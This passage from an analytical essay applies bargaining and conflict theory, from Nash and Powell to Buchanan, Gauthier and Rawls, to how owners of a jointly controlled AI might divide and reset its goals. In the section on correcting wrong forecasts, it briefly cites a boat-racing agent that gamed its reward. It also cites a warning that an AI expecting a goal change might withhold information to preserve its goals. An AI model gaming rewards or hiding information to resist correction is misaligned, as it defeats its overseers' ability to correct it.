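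Hirshleifer applied this approach to conflict in the late 1980s and added the choice between arms and production. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had modelled the same choice in 1954, but other economists took little notice. In 1996, Stergios Skaperdas showed that the formula follows from a short list of general conditions. One is that the outcome of a conflict between two parties depends only on those two parties' arms. This condition might not hold for a jointly controlled AI with several owners, since an owner outside the quarrel could cut off one side's supply of chips.

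Parties can build threat capacity without arming. *Bargaining versus Fighting* (Skaperdas, 2006) treats both litigation costs and arming as ways to influence what happens if a negotiation fails. Companies that shared an AI could prepare for a reset by hiring lawyers, buying up suppliers or recruiting one another's researchers. Their contest would look more like Tullock's lobbying than an arms race, but they would have the same incentive to build capacity before the reset.

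### How the contest differs from an arms race

Many people picture an arms race as a spiral in which each side reacts to what the other has built. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, put this idea into equations in the 1930s. In his model, a country increases its arms in response to its rival's stock and its own grievances, while the burden of its existing arms holds it back. If the reactions outweigh the burden, both stocks grow without limit.

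Parties behave differently before a reset because they anticipate a particular negotiation. If B spends $x_2$, A's best choice is to spend $\sqrt{60x_2} - x_2$. A should spend about 12.3 if B spends 5, and 15 if B spends 15. But if B spends 30, A should cut back to about 12.4, because catching up would cost more than it was worth. If B spends 60, A should spend nothing and accept its guaranteed 20 units. Spending therefore settles at 15 each instead of escalating.

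The difference matters for a party that hopes its own cut will prompt the other to cut. In Richardson's model, a cut by one side reduces the pressure on the other. In the contest, if B cut its spending from 15 to 10 units, A's best reply would fall only to about 14.5. A would have almost no reason to follow, and B would lose part of its share, so the two parties would have to cut together.

Threat capacity can also prevent an attack, which the simple contest leaves out. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, study two countries that choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices and then decide whether to attack. If they go to war, the winner takes part of the loser's future resources. Otherwise, they choose their arms again in the next period.

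When war is too costly for the countries to always fight but not costly enough to rule it out, the model has no stable peace between two equally armed countries. Either country could save money by arming slightly less, since its rival would still find a war too costly. If both did so for long enough, one of them could gain by arming heavily and attacking. The countries therefore vary their arms unpredictably. They sometimes choose low "dove" levels, which save money but invite attack, and sometimes high "hawk" levels, which allow them to attack doves. "Deterrent" levels fall in between and are a poor choice against doves but strong enough to discourage hawks.

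Jackson and Morelli then allow for a settlement, in which a weakly armed country pays a strongly armed one not to attack. The settlement lasts for one period, after which the countries choose their arms again and need a new one, much as they would under a series of resets. When they arm, the countries do not know whether a settlement will be possible. As the chance of a settlement rises, they choose deterrent levels less often and hawk levels more often. Doves lose less to hawks when they can buy them off, so it takes more hawks to restore the balance between the strategies.

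Wars become less frequent as a result, but more likely whenever the countries cannot settle. Their total expected welfare does not change, because the extra arming cancels the benefit of avoiding wars. This holds until settlement becomes so likely that deterrent levels disappear. For a jointly controlled AI, this would mean that more reliable negotiation would not necessarily leave the parties better off, and that they would be more heavily armed if negotiation failed.

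The historical support is suggestive. Jackson and Morelli compare their model's predictions with data from 1816 to 2000 in the Correlates of War, a dataset on conflicts and military power. They find that peace became more common while differences in countries' armaments widened, as the model predicts. But many other changes in that period, including the invention of nuclear weapons, could have contributed to the pattern.

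### Capability that remains after the deal

After the negotiation, the parties still have whatever they built for it, but the contest model assumes that the new division is secure once they agree to it. Hoffmann (2007), in *The Social Benefit of War*, examines what happens when they can use those arms to seize part of each other's new shares. Each party still receives its outside option plus half the surplus, but it must also be able to defend what it receives.

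In this model, each party spends

$$\left(w + (2-w)\theta\right)\frac{V}{4}$$

where $\theta$ is the effectiveness of arms used for attack compared with arms used for defence. The formula applies when $\theta$ is no more than one half and an attacker can use everything it seizes. If $\theta$ is zero, the new shares are secure and the result is the familiar 15 units. If arms are half as effective in attack as in defence, each party in the example spends 32.5 units. Neither attacks, because both have spent enough on defence to make an attack pointless, but together they have wasted 65 of the 100 units.

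On these numbers, each party keeps 17.5 units by agreeing, slightly more than the 15 it would expect from fighting. If a fight destroyed 20 units instead of 40, each would keep 15 by agreeing and could expect 20 from fighting. Hoffmann concludes that a war that is not too destructive can leave both sides better off than a settlement. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that a war uses up the arms and settles ownership for good, while a negotiated division remains open to attack. Real wars often leave both sides armed and ownership still in dispute.

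After a reset, a party would still have the separate AI programme that helped it obtain a larger share, along with any cyber weapons it had built to disrupt the shared system. If the other party could not trust the new division to last, it would need to keep spending on protection as well as on its position in the next negotiation.

### Several resets, or one permanent deal

In the simplest version of the model, more frequent resets leave total waste unchanged, because each reset decides a smaller part of the AI's value. Suppose the AI is worth 50 units in its first ten years and 50 in the next ten. If the parties negotiate separately over each period, each party spends $0.6 \times 50/4$, or 7.5 units, before each reset. Together they waste 15 units per reset and 30 in total, the same as they would before a single negotiation over the full 100.

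| Arrangement | Spending by each party before each negotiation | Total waste |
|---|---|---|
| One reset over 100 units | 15 | 30 |
| Two resets over 50 units each | 7.5 | 30 |
| Ten resets over 10 units each | 1.5 | 30 |
| A permanent deal that the parties foresee | 15 | 30 |
| A permanent deal that the parties do not foresee | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that threat capacity built for one reset is useless at the next. If the capacity lasted indefinitely, each party would spend 15 units before the first of the two resets and nothing before the second, because it would already have more than the second reset alone would justify. The total would still be 30, but both parties would be fully armed from the start.

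A permanent deal avoids this waste only in some cases. If the parties know that a treaty will permanently fix their shares according to their strength on the day they sign, they have as much reason to build beforehand as they would before a reset over the same value. The permanent deal wastes less if they agree on it before either has had a chance to prepare, which is the optimistic case for a values handshake. Equally matched parties that could sign at once would choose an even split and avoid wasting the 30 units.

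A comparison between resets and permanent shares should therefore include the period well before the first reset. If the parties took five years to negotiate a treaty with fixed shares, they might by then have caused most of the waste that its supporters hoped to avoid.

### What makes the number and timing of resets matter

Several features of real negotiations would break the equality in the table. The effects of fixed costs, surprise and frequent small resets, described below, are extensions of the example and do not come from any published study.

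Frequent resets waste more if the parties must spend a fixed amount preparing for each one. Suppose each party must spend 2 units before it can compete in any reset, for instance to keep a separate AI team or a military command in readiness. One reset over the full 100 units would then waste 34 units, two would waste 38 and five would waste 50. With more than seven resets, too little would be at stake in each for it to be worthwhile for both parties to prepare. Some resets might then pass without a full contest, but if one party stayed unprepared, the other could gain a great deal by preparing alone.

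A party that wins more of the AI's output at the first reset may also be able to use it to build threat capacity with fewer resources before the second. If this made each unit won at the first reset worth 1.2 units, the parties would spend 9 units each before it instead of 7.5, and the total waste would rise from 30 to 33. In an even contest, neither party would gain an advantage from the extra spending. The effect would be small for parties that could already build all the threat capacity they wanted, but an extra share of computing power could matter a great deal to a party that had little of its own.

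In the extreme case, a party might fight at the first reset to avoid ever facing another. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) shows that two sides can rationally go to war even when they agree about the odds and would do better in the short run by settling. If they settle, they have to arm again for the next negotiation, whereas a victory can give the winner a lasting advantage. The result requires only that the two sides cannot make binding agreements about future arms.

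The 2006 survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas contains a two-period version, in which a war in the first period eliminates the loser and destroys the same fraction of the value in both periods. If two equally armed parties contest an AI worth 50 units in each period, a war that destroys 40 per cent of the value gives each an expected 30 units. A settlement gives each 25 units in the first period and another 25 in the second, less the 7.5 it would spend on the second contest, for a total of 42.5, so they should settle. If a war destroyed only 10 per cent, it would give each an expected 45 units and a settlement only 38.75. Fighting is the better choice when war destroys less than 20 per cent. If the parties valued the second period half as much as the first, they would fight only if war destroyed less than about 14 per cent.

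A settlement is harder to sustain when the parties can arm for a war. If the AI's value is divided among many resets, each party spends little on arms before the first one. Either party could then make a single large investment in arms, break the agreement and fight for all the remaining value. The table assumes that a breakdown would destroy 40 per cent of the value, that the loser would be eliminated and that arms last for only one reset.

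| Number of equal resets | Rival's spending before the first reset | Kept by settling every time | Expected from one large build-up and a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 35 | about 25 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 35 | about 34 |
| 5 | 3 | 35 | about 36 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 35 | about 42.5 |

With five resets, a party could spend about 10.4 units against its rival's 3 and have a 78 per cent chance of taking the 60 units that survived. It would expect to get slightly more this way than by settling. To prevent this, each party would have to spend more than the contest over the next division required, so the total waste would exceed 30. The extra arms would serve the same purpose as the deterrent levels in Jackson and Morelli's model. The danger is smaller if arms last, since both parties are then well armed from the start, or if each can see the other's build-up in time to respond.

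Growth in the value of the AI also affects the timing. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds that waste can increase when parties care more about the future and when their resources can grow faster. The example shows part of the reason. If A and B could spend no more than 10 units each today, they could waste at most 20 before a permanent deal signed now. If they instead divided the value between two resets and gained resources before the second, each could spend the full 7.5 units before each reset, and together they would waste 30. The early deal wastes less here because the parties cannot yet spend more.

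The parties waste even less if they agree to a permanent division before they know how much the AI will be worth. If they expected it to produce 100 units, they would waste 30 competing over the division. If it later became clear that the AI would produce another 900, a reset over that additional value would waste 270. Growth that everyone foresaw would make less difference, because the parties would take it into account before signing the permanent deal.

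Surprise reduces waste only when the parties don't expect a reset at all. If they know that one could happen but not when, they have to stay ready. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a reset over 100 units, and any threat capacity lasts only a year. Each party would spend 1.5 units every year, or 15 over the ten years that pass on average before a reset. They would waste the same amount if they knew the date, but their spending would rise as it approached instead of staying steady.

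A treaty can also combine a fixed deadline with an event that triggers the reset sooner. Under Forethought's draft, the members would know the latest possible date for replacing the interim terms but might disagree about how soon AGI would trigger an earlier replacement. A member that expected AGI sooner than the others did would have reason to begin preparing first.

### A final reset that locks the goals

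The stakes change most if one reset is the last, because it would determine how the parties divide all the value the AI produces afterwards. This might happen because the parties decide that nobody should be able to alter the AI's goals after a certain date, or because the AI becomes too powerful for anyone to alter them.

Suppose the AI produces 20 units between one reset and the next, and the parties value each period at 96 per cent of the one before. An ordinary reset divides 20 units, so each party spends 3 beforehand. A reset that fixed the shares permanently would divide the whole series, which has a present value of 500 units, so each party would spend 75.

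In the basic model, the final reset leaves the total waste unchanged. If the ordinary resets continued forever, the parties would waste 6 units before each one, and the present value of that series is also 150. The lock brings all of this waste forward to a single date. Both parties would then be 25 times as heavily equipped as before an ordinary reset, when a failed negotiation would harm them most.

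A lock would also weaken one of the main reasons for restraint. Parties that expect to meet again indefinitely can agree to spend nothing on threat capacity and threaten to resume the contest if either cheats. Suppose each reset concerns 100 units. A party that cheated would gain 30 units once, because a tiny amount of threat capacity would raise its share from 50 to 80, but it would lose 15 units at every later reset. The threat is enough to deter cheating if the parties value each reset at least two-thirds as highly as the one before. A spending limit of 5 units each would be easier to sustain than an agreement to spend nothing. A cheater would gain only about 5.4 units and lose 10 at each later reset, so the parties would need to value each reset only about 35 per cent as highly as the one before.

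After a final reset, there is no later contest in which to punish cheating, so both parties have reason to compete in full. If they know in advance which reset is the last, the threat of punishment also loses its force at the reset before it, and restraint can break down at every earlier reset in the same way. Locking the goals at an uncertain date would weaken restraint less, because the parties could never be sure that a negotiation was their last.

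Each party would also spend resources trying to move the date of the lock, unless the treaty had already set one that neither could change. Suppose A can currently build at half of B's cost but expects B to catch up before the following reset. A would receive 60 per cent of the 500 units if the goals were locked now, but only half if they were locked after B had caught up. Before counting the cost of threat capacity, A would therefore gain 50 units by bringing the lock forward, and B would gain as much by delaying it.

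## What periodic revision gains, and whether following power is fair

Locking the AI's goals would end the contests over them, but it would also lock in any mistakes in the terms. Periodic revision offers three gains. The parties can correct terms that rested on wrong forecasts. They can adjust to changed populations and admit new parties. They can also persuade a party to stay when it has grown strong enough to do better by leaving. Only this last gain requires each party's share to follow its power.

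### Correcting wrong forecasts

Most treaties already expire on a known date. In *The Continent of International Law*, political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2020) reports that the typical agreement in a random sample of 234 from the United Nations Treaty Series has a fixed term. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements set an end date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed term can make a state's promise more credible when the future is hard to predict, contrary to the common view that permanent commitments are more credible. A state that might lose badly from an unforeseen change can keep to terms that will soon end, but it might refuse to sign permanent ones or break them later. About 60 per cent of the agreements in the sample faced high uncertainty, and fixed terms were more common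 among them.

The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on surplus American farm produce between 1957 and 1967, and their cooperation continued as the terms changed. All four agreements covered large amounts of cotton, but the governments dropped tobacco and tallow from some later agreements, and the total value rose, fell and rose again.

The best interval between revisions depends on how quickly the parties can learn. In Koremenos's model in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states do not know how an agreement will divide the gains until they have lived under it. The more uncertain they are, the shorter the term they want. Random variation in outcomes makes them want a longer term, since one bad year may reveal little about the agreement itself. Her *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005) adds that states use fixed terms more when they dislike risk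 and less when such terms are costly. For a jointly controlled AI, the cost would include whatever the parties spent on threat capacity before each reset.

An AI's goals are especially likely to need correction. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them to an incomplete contract, which does not specify what the parties want in every situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Designers cannot foresee every such case, and they do not know how to train a system to pursue some of the goals they can describe.

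People who draft contracts sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. They may plan to renegotiate or let a third party, such as a court, fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that AI designers could do the same. They discuss a designer and a machine, but several owners would have the same reasons to wait for better information. They also warn that an AI that predicts a change to its goals might withhold information to preserve them. A published reset date would make the change easy to predict.

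Owners can correct for a wrong forecast by looking at what the AI has produced, without comparing their strength. Suppose A relies on the AI's medical research and B on its energy research, and they expected each to be worth 50 units. If the medical research turns out to be worth 70 and the energy research 30, they can restore equal shares by giving B some of the medical benefits. An owner might still threaten to block the correction unless it got something in return, so a treaty would have to keep such corrections separate from bargaining over shares.

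Without corrections, a party may leave even if its strength has not changed. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (Bowen, Lammert and Levkun, 2025) models an agreement that favours one party, but nobody knows which at the start. The parties find out as disputes arise, and either can leave at any time. In an abstract, Bowen reports that a party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other, and that such agreements can last too long or end too soon. Vague terms prolong them by slowing learning. A reset that corrected the imbalance would give the disappointed party a reason to stay.

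### Changed populations and new parties

A division can also become outdated when the people it serves change. Suppose A and B each had 100 million people when they agreed on equal shares, and A now has 150 million. Equal shares per person would give A 60 units and B 40, which the parties could work out from a census. If a third party joined and brought enough computing power to raise the AI's value from 100 to 150 units, all three could have 50, and neither founder would get less than under the original split.

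People who have given their word may feel honour-bound to keep it even after the terms come to seem unfair, but later generations, who made no such promise, may not feel bound. The economist James Buchanan discussed this problem in *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). Governments can change much sooner than generations do. In *Re-election and Renegotiation*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model negotiations with a government that may lose its next election, and give the Paris climate agreement and the Iran deal as recent cases in which successors might not honour what earlier governments signed. A reset would let new governments and generations agree to terms of their own.

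Rules based on population or membership create incentives too. If every member received an equal share, a country could gain by having an ally join as a separate member. If each citizen counted for a share, a country could gain by annexing territory by force. But neither rule rewards a party for buying missiles or a second AI that it never uses.

A newcomer that already has a powerful AI may refuse to join unless its share reflects what it could do alone. The members then face the same choice as they would with an existing member that had grown strong.

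### Keeping in a party that has grown strong

Suppose A and B have fixed equal shares, and A's chance of prevailing after a breakdown rises to 0.9. A now expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 units from leaving and 50 from staying. If A leaves, B's expected payoff falls from 50 to 6, and the breakdown destroys 40 units.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the general condition. Let $p$ be a party's chance of winning, $d$ the fraction of the value that fighting destroys and $s$ the party's present share. The party prefers to fight when

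$$p(1-d) > s$$

In the example, $d$ is 0.4 and $s$ is 0.5, so A has a reason to leave only once its chance of winning exceeds five in six. A can therefore grow much stronger than B before it has a reason to abandon fixed terms.

The international coffee agreements show how a treaty can survive a change in bargaining strength. The 1962 agreement set export quotas to raise and stabilise prices, and these also determined each exporter's number of votes. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while many African countries, whose production was growing fast, wanted quotas that could change. Koremenos argues that the dispute would have been intractable without a limited term. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent in 1962 to 30.8 per cent in 1983. The African countries gained strength by growing coffee, which had a use outside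 the negotiations, but a party preparing to renegotiate a jointly controlled AI's goals might gain the same kind of advantage from a weapon.

A strong party would find little support in treaty law for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how states might end an agreement to restrict AI development. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can cite an unforeseen change of circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke thinks this might apply if an outside state gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. A member's own growth in strength looks like a much weaker excuse. But Finke expects that states would be more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them no plausible exit.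 A court ruling also would not give B back the 44 units it lost.

The danger of conflict grows as the parties' shares diverge from their power. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) models two states bargaining over territory. Both know the odds of winning a war, but neither knows how heavily the other would weigh the losses from fighting. The state content with the current division must decide how much to offer its rival. A larger offer makes an attack less likely but leaves the state making it with less territory.

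Suppose the states hold equal territory, but one has a 0.9 chance of winning a war. Each state's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from zero to the value of all the territory. If the weaker state's cost is 0.4 of that value, its best offer is to give the stronger state 60 per cent of the territory. The stronger state still attacks if its own cost is below 0.3, so the risk of war is 30 per cent. Averaged over the weaker state's possible costs, the risk is 24 per cent. Powell's general formula for this average risk is $g - g^2$, where $g$ is the gap between a state's chance of winning and its share of the territory, up to a gap of one half.

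| Gap between chance of winning and share | Probability of war |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 24% |
| 0.5 or more | 25% |

The exact percentages depend on the range of costs Powell assumes, but under much more general assumptions, war is still least likely when the division of benefits matches the balance of power. This contradicts two older theories. One expects peace when states are equally strong, and the other when one state is far stronger than the rest. In Powell's model, a very uneven balance is safe if the division is equally uneven. He suggests that statistical studies of past wars disagree partly because they do not account for how the states had divided the benefits before.

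Powell's 1996 model has only two states, and their power never changes, so matching shares to power has no downside in the model. But before a reset, the parties can compete to change the balance of power.

### When following power is worth its cost

Suppose each reset applies Nash's rule to the parties' current outside options, so that every change in their strength affects their shares. This is full tracking of power, and in the contest model it leads A and B to waste 30 units. Fixed shares avoid that contest, but one party may grow strong enough to leave and then do so, which destroys 40 units. If this happens with probability $q$, the expected loss is $40q$. Full tracking is better only if

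$$40q > 30, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.75$$

A one-in-four risk of exit would lose the parties 10 units on average, a third of what they waste under tracking. A values handshake would never be worthwhile with these numbers, because the parties would waste 50 units.

The table extends the comparison to breakdowns of different severity. These results follow from the example and come from no published study.

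| Units a breakdown would destroy | Chance of winning above which leaving pays | Waste from full tracking | Probability of exit above which tracking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63% | 40 | tracking never pays |
| 30 | 71% | 35 | tracking never pays |
| 40 | 83% | 30 | 75% |
| 45 | 91% | 27.5 | 61% |
| 50 or more | no party gains by leaving | 25 or less | tracking never pays |

If a breakdown would destroy less than a third of the value, tracking wastes more than the breakdown would. If it would destroy half or more, even a party certain to win would get no more than its present 50 units, so neither party has a reason to leave. Full tracking can therefore be worthwhile only when a breakdown would destroy between a third and a half of the value. This range would be wider if the fixed shares were unequal, because a party with a small share has less to lose by leaving.

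This comparison leaves out what the parties spend on arming under fixed terms. If B had no threat capacity at all, A could spend almost nothing, break the agreement and take the 60 units that survived. In the contest model, spending about half a unit each is enough to prevent this. Against a rival that has spent half a unit, an attacker does best by spending 5 units, which gives it about a 91 per cent chance of success. It would then expect to keep 49.5 units, the same as in peace. Including both parties' spending in the cost of fixed terms lowers the threshold for $q$ only slightly, from 0.75 to about 0.73.

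Deterrence costs more if the parties must keep paying for it, and in Powell's 2006 article that expense can itself lead to war. If the AI's value arrived in ten equal instalments and arms lasted for only one instalment, each party would need to spend about 4 units in all. Their combined spending of about 8 units would still be well below 30. But each party must trust the other not to exceed the agreed level, and such a balance may be unstable, as in Jackson and Morelli's model.

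Even without a scheduled reset, the parties might avoid an exit. If both know that A can get 54 by leaving, B does best to offer A 54 at once and keep 46 instead of 6. Powell shows that, when fighting is costly and both sides know the odds and costs, the satisfied side always prefers such a concession to war. A would then leave only if something blocked the deal, such as disagreement about A's strength or a treaty that nobody can amend. A rule that fully tracked power would give A 74 units, 20 more than it needs to stay, so a rule that tracked power only partly might prevent the exit with less waste.

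Conceding computing power to A might not settle the matter, because it would strengthen A for the next reset. Powell gives the Golan Heights and Czechoslovakia before the Second World War as examples of territory that affected future bargaining power. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned more.

Full tracking could also lead a party that expects to become weaker to break the agreement. Suppose A and B are equally strong now, all 100 units are still to come, and both know that A's chance of winning will be 0.9 by the reset. B can expect only 26 units at the reset but 30 if it breaks the agreement now. B would stay if A could commit to leaving it more than 30, but A would have an incentive to break that commitment once it was stronger. In Powell's 2006 analysis, large, rapid shifts in power cause wars in this way.

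Tracking would also waste less if A grew strong because it could build threat capacity at a ninth of B's cost. The two would then spend about 11 units in total before a reset instead of 30. The losses from a breakdown may also exceed the 40 units, because a war or a hurried race to build separate systems could harm people who have no share in the AI. Including their losses would strengthen the case for whichever arrangement made a breakdown less likely.

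### Whether terms that ignore power can last

Buchanan believed that people would not keep to terms for long if the terms ignored power. He assumed that people compare what they have with their "renegotiation expectations", meaning what they could expect if everyone negotiated afresh. If the present terms fall within those expectations, people are more likely to comply without compulsion.

He then argues that what people could expect depends on how they would fare without an agreement, which Buchanan calls the natural distribution. It serves the same purpose as the threat point in Nash's theory. A government can enforce terms that have moved far from this distribution, but enforcement costs more as more people break the rules, and the government may lose the will to continue. In practice, the parties may have to renegotiate.

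Buchanan illustrates this with two people who would have 10 and 2 units in anarchy, after using some of their resources for attack and defence. They agree to disarm, which gives each of them 5 more, so they have 15 and 7. Years later, the first person comes to think that anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. He fears that the other will stop respecting the agreement, so he accepts a new division of 13 and 9.

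The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Buchanan draws. The second person has 7 units under the old terms and could expect only 6 in anarchy, so he would lose 1 unit by carrying out a threat to leave, while the first person would lose 9. Given that difference, Nash's rule would call for a new division of 11 and 11, but Powell's condition would require no change. The old terms don't match the balance of power, but they would fail only if the second person could break them without a return to anarchy.

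Buchanan could reply that people seldom have to choose between full compliance and anarchy, because they can break individual rules when they expect to escape punishment. A party that resented its share of a jointly controlled AI could underreport its computing power or delay its contributions while remaining a member. Neither Nash's rule nor Powell's condition would capture this slow loss of cooperation.

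He also has a reason to prefer scheduled revision to improvised demands. In his view, people need predictable rules more than unchanging ones, and shares can change without violating anyone's rights if they change by a process everyone has accepted. He thinks owners of inherited wealth have the most reason to accept such changes, because their wealth, unlike a skill, could easily pass to someone else in a struggle. A share in an AI is like inherited wealth in this respect.

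Buchanan says that the parties have to start from where they are, and that recognising this is not a defence of the existing order. He does not claim that terms are just because they match power. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) describes his theory as having "starting positions but no Original Position". The Original Position is Rawls's name for an idealised situation in which people choose principles of justice.

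### Whether coerced parties have a reason to comply

The philosopher David Gauthier agreed with Buchanan that rational people should be able to accept the terms out of self-interest, but disagreed about where bargaining should begin. In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point, the outcome of life without cooperation, and Harsanyi's, the threat point. His own starting point excludes any advantage that people gain by making others worse off. He calls this condition the proviso and derives it from John Locke's requirement that people who take property leave "enough, and as good" for others.

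Gauthier's argument has two premises. The first is that a fair procedure cannot correct an unfair start. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's statement that fair procedures "yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". The second premise is that someone who accepts bad terms because of a threat has a reason to keep to them only while the threat lasts.

Slavery is the hardest case for Buchanan. Econlib's *Limits of Liberty Reading Guide* (2019) quotes his claim that even a contract of slavery could benefit both sides, since they would put fewer resources into attack and defence. Gauthier's objection applies here. The slaves accepted the contract only because of the masters' guards, and once the masters dismiss them, the slaves have no reason to go on working. If the masters keep the guards, they lose the saving that was supposed to make the contract worthwhile.

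The same problem would arise if B accepted 26 units at a reset because its chance of winning had fallen to 0.1. If B later recovered and the parties were equally strong again, it could expect 30 by leaving. Having accepted 26 out of weakness would give B no reason to wait for the next reset, so A would have to maintain its lead to hold B to the terms.

The objection is weaker when the coerced party still gains from the agreement. If A's weapon could destroy 20 of B's units, Nash's rule would give B 40. If B then found a defence, it could expect 30 by leaving, so it would still do better to stay. Gauthier would have to say that B should resist the terms because of how A obtained them, even if B ends up worse off.

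Buchanan has two answers. First, the threat never ends, because either party can always return both to anarchy, and that prospect can take the place of guards. Second, the parties can revise the terms again if the balance of power changes. Econlib's account of his theory describes a social contract that people continually renegotiate. Gauthier can respond that this commits the parties to maintaining their threats indefinitely, and the contest model can be used to estimate the resources that would take.

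Buchanan also answers that Gauthier's starting point may give a strong party no reason to join. If A can expect 54 units from a fight, a fair starting point that leads to equal shares offers it only 50. Gauthier can reply that A's 54 units include what it would take from B, and that rewarding A for this encourages every party to prepare to do the same. That gives B a reason to object, but A still expects more from a fight than from equal shares, so Gauthier needs A to value an agreement that B will keep willingly, without inspections or a standing force to enforce it.

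The proviso would still allow some forms of strength to count. *Bargaining for Justice* (Hardin, 2009) explains that under Gauthier's theory, the parties divide only the surplus from cooperation, beyond what each could have produced without the others. A second AI that would save A 10 units in a breakdown makes B no worse off, so it could raise A's share from 50 to 55, while a weapon aimed at B could not raise it. A could therefore gain from building the second AI just for the reset, if building it used less than 5 units.

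### Whether a threat can make a division fair

The political philosopher John Rawls objected to threats on different grounds. He was responding to another philosopher, R. B. Braithwaite, who used game theory in 1955 to settle an imaginary dispute between two musicians. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano, and each spoils the other's music if both play at once. Matthew would rather both play than neither, whereas Luke prefers silence to the noise. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite concluded that a fair division would give Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17.

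Matthew gets 60 per cent of the evenings, almost exactly the share that A gets in the reset example by building a weapon that could destroy 20 of B's units. Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, rejects this reasoning and concludes that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". If Matthew were a drummer who did not care whether Luke played, and Luke were a violinist who played sonatas, the same method would let Matthew play whenever he liked.

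Rawls accepts that game theory may describe how rational people without morals would behave, but he objects to starting from a particular dispute and treating the parties' preferences and positions as settled. In his own account, people first agree on the principles by which they will judge all complaints. Those principles will bind them in future circumstances that nobody can foresee, so each person has reason to avoid a rule that only suits their present position. Rawls compares this to designing a practice in which your enemy will assign your place. He allows unequal shares only if the inequality works to everyone's advantage.

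If each reset divided influence over the AI's goals according to power, the parties could reopen the division after learning who was stronger. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate bargaining advantages that build up over time. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but his 1958 paper applies its principles to nations and firms as well as individuals. On that view, the parties could revise the AI's goals at a reset, but any strength they had gained since the last one should not affect their shares.

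Buchanan argues against Rawls that these principles may fail when power is very unequal. Rawls assumes that the parties are equal enough in power and ability that none can dominate the others, and a party with a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight does not meet that condition. One could add that if morality exists for mutual advantage, it must offer such a party at least what it could get alone.

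Rawls answers that people who have accepted the benefits of a fair practice have a "duty of fair play" to comply when their own turn comes, even at some cost, and that they owe this to the others. If A had accepted equal shares while the two parties were equally strong, it could not withdraw just because it had become able to get 54. Rawls also distinguishes his view from the ancient idea of justice as a truce between people of similar strength. The obligations of a truce end when the balance of power changes, which is when the duty of fair play begins to matter.

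How the weaker party would fare under each arrangement depends on whether the stronger one accepts that duty. Suppose, in the spirit of Rawls's test, that B expects an enemy to give it the weaker place, with a one-in-ten chance of winning. Under fixed equal shares, B has 50 units if A honours the agreement and an expected 6 if A leaves. Under full tracking, B has 26, or 11 after spending 15 on threat capacity. A party that doubted its rival would play fair might therefore choose to let shares follow power, even though it considered the result unfair. B would do much better under a rule that conceded only the 54 units A needed to stay, which would leave B with 46 before any spending on threat capacity.

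## Division rules that give threats less weight

Nash's rule can give a strong party far more than it needs to stay in the agreement, so both parties have a reason to arm in the hope of winning the extra. They can avoid much of the spending on arms by agreeing in advance on a rule that rewards strength less, but it is hard to find one that still gives the stronger party enough to stay.

### Three ways to divide a disputed resource

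Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, study two parties that dispute a piece of land. Each party also has its own land and a supply of labour, which it can use to make guns or produce goods. The parties first choose how many guns to build, then divide the disputed land by a rule both knew from the start. If they fought instead, the winner would take all the disputed land, and each side's odds would depend on how many guns both had. The model can also describe a lawsuit, with legal costs in place of guns.

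Fighting destroys nothing in this model, but the parties still prefer to divide the land. Each extra acre is worth less to a party that already has plenty, so half the land for certain is worth more than an even chance of getting all of it.

The three rules below use three numbers for each party. $V$ is what the party actually receives. $U$, its threat payoff, is what it could expect from a fight. $W$, its ideal payoff, is what it would get if the other party took the smallest share it would accept rather than fight.

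| Rule | What it makes equal for the two parties | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | The gain over the threat payoff | $V_A - U_A = V_B - U_B$ |
| Equal sacrifice | The loss compared with the ideal payoff | $W_A - V_A = W_B - V_B$ |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The fraction of the way from threat payoff to ideal payoff | $\frac{V_A - U_A}{W_A - U_A} = \frac{V_B - U_B}{W_B - U_B}$ |

A variant of the 100-unit example shows how the three rules differ. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of an AI's output, and $x$ units are worth $10\sqrt{x}$ to the party that receives them. All 100 units are worth 100, but 50 units are worth about 71. The winner of a fight would get all 100 units, and the fight would destroy none of them. When the parties are equally strong, each has a threat payoff of 50, and all three rules give each party half the output.

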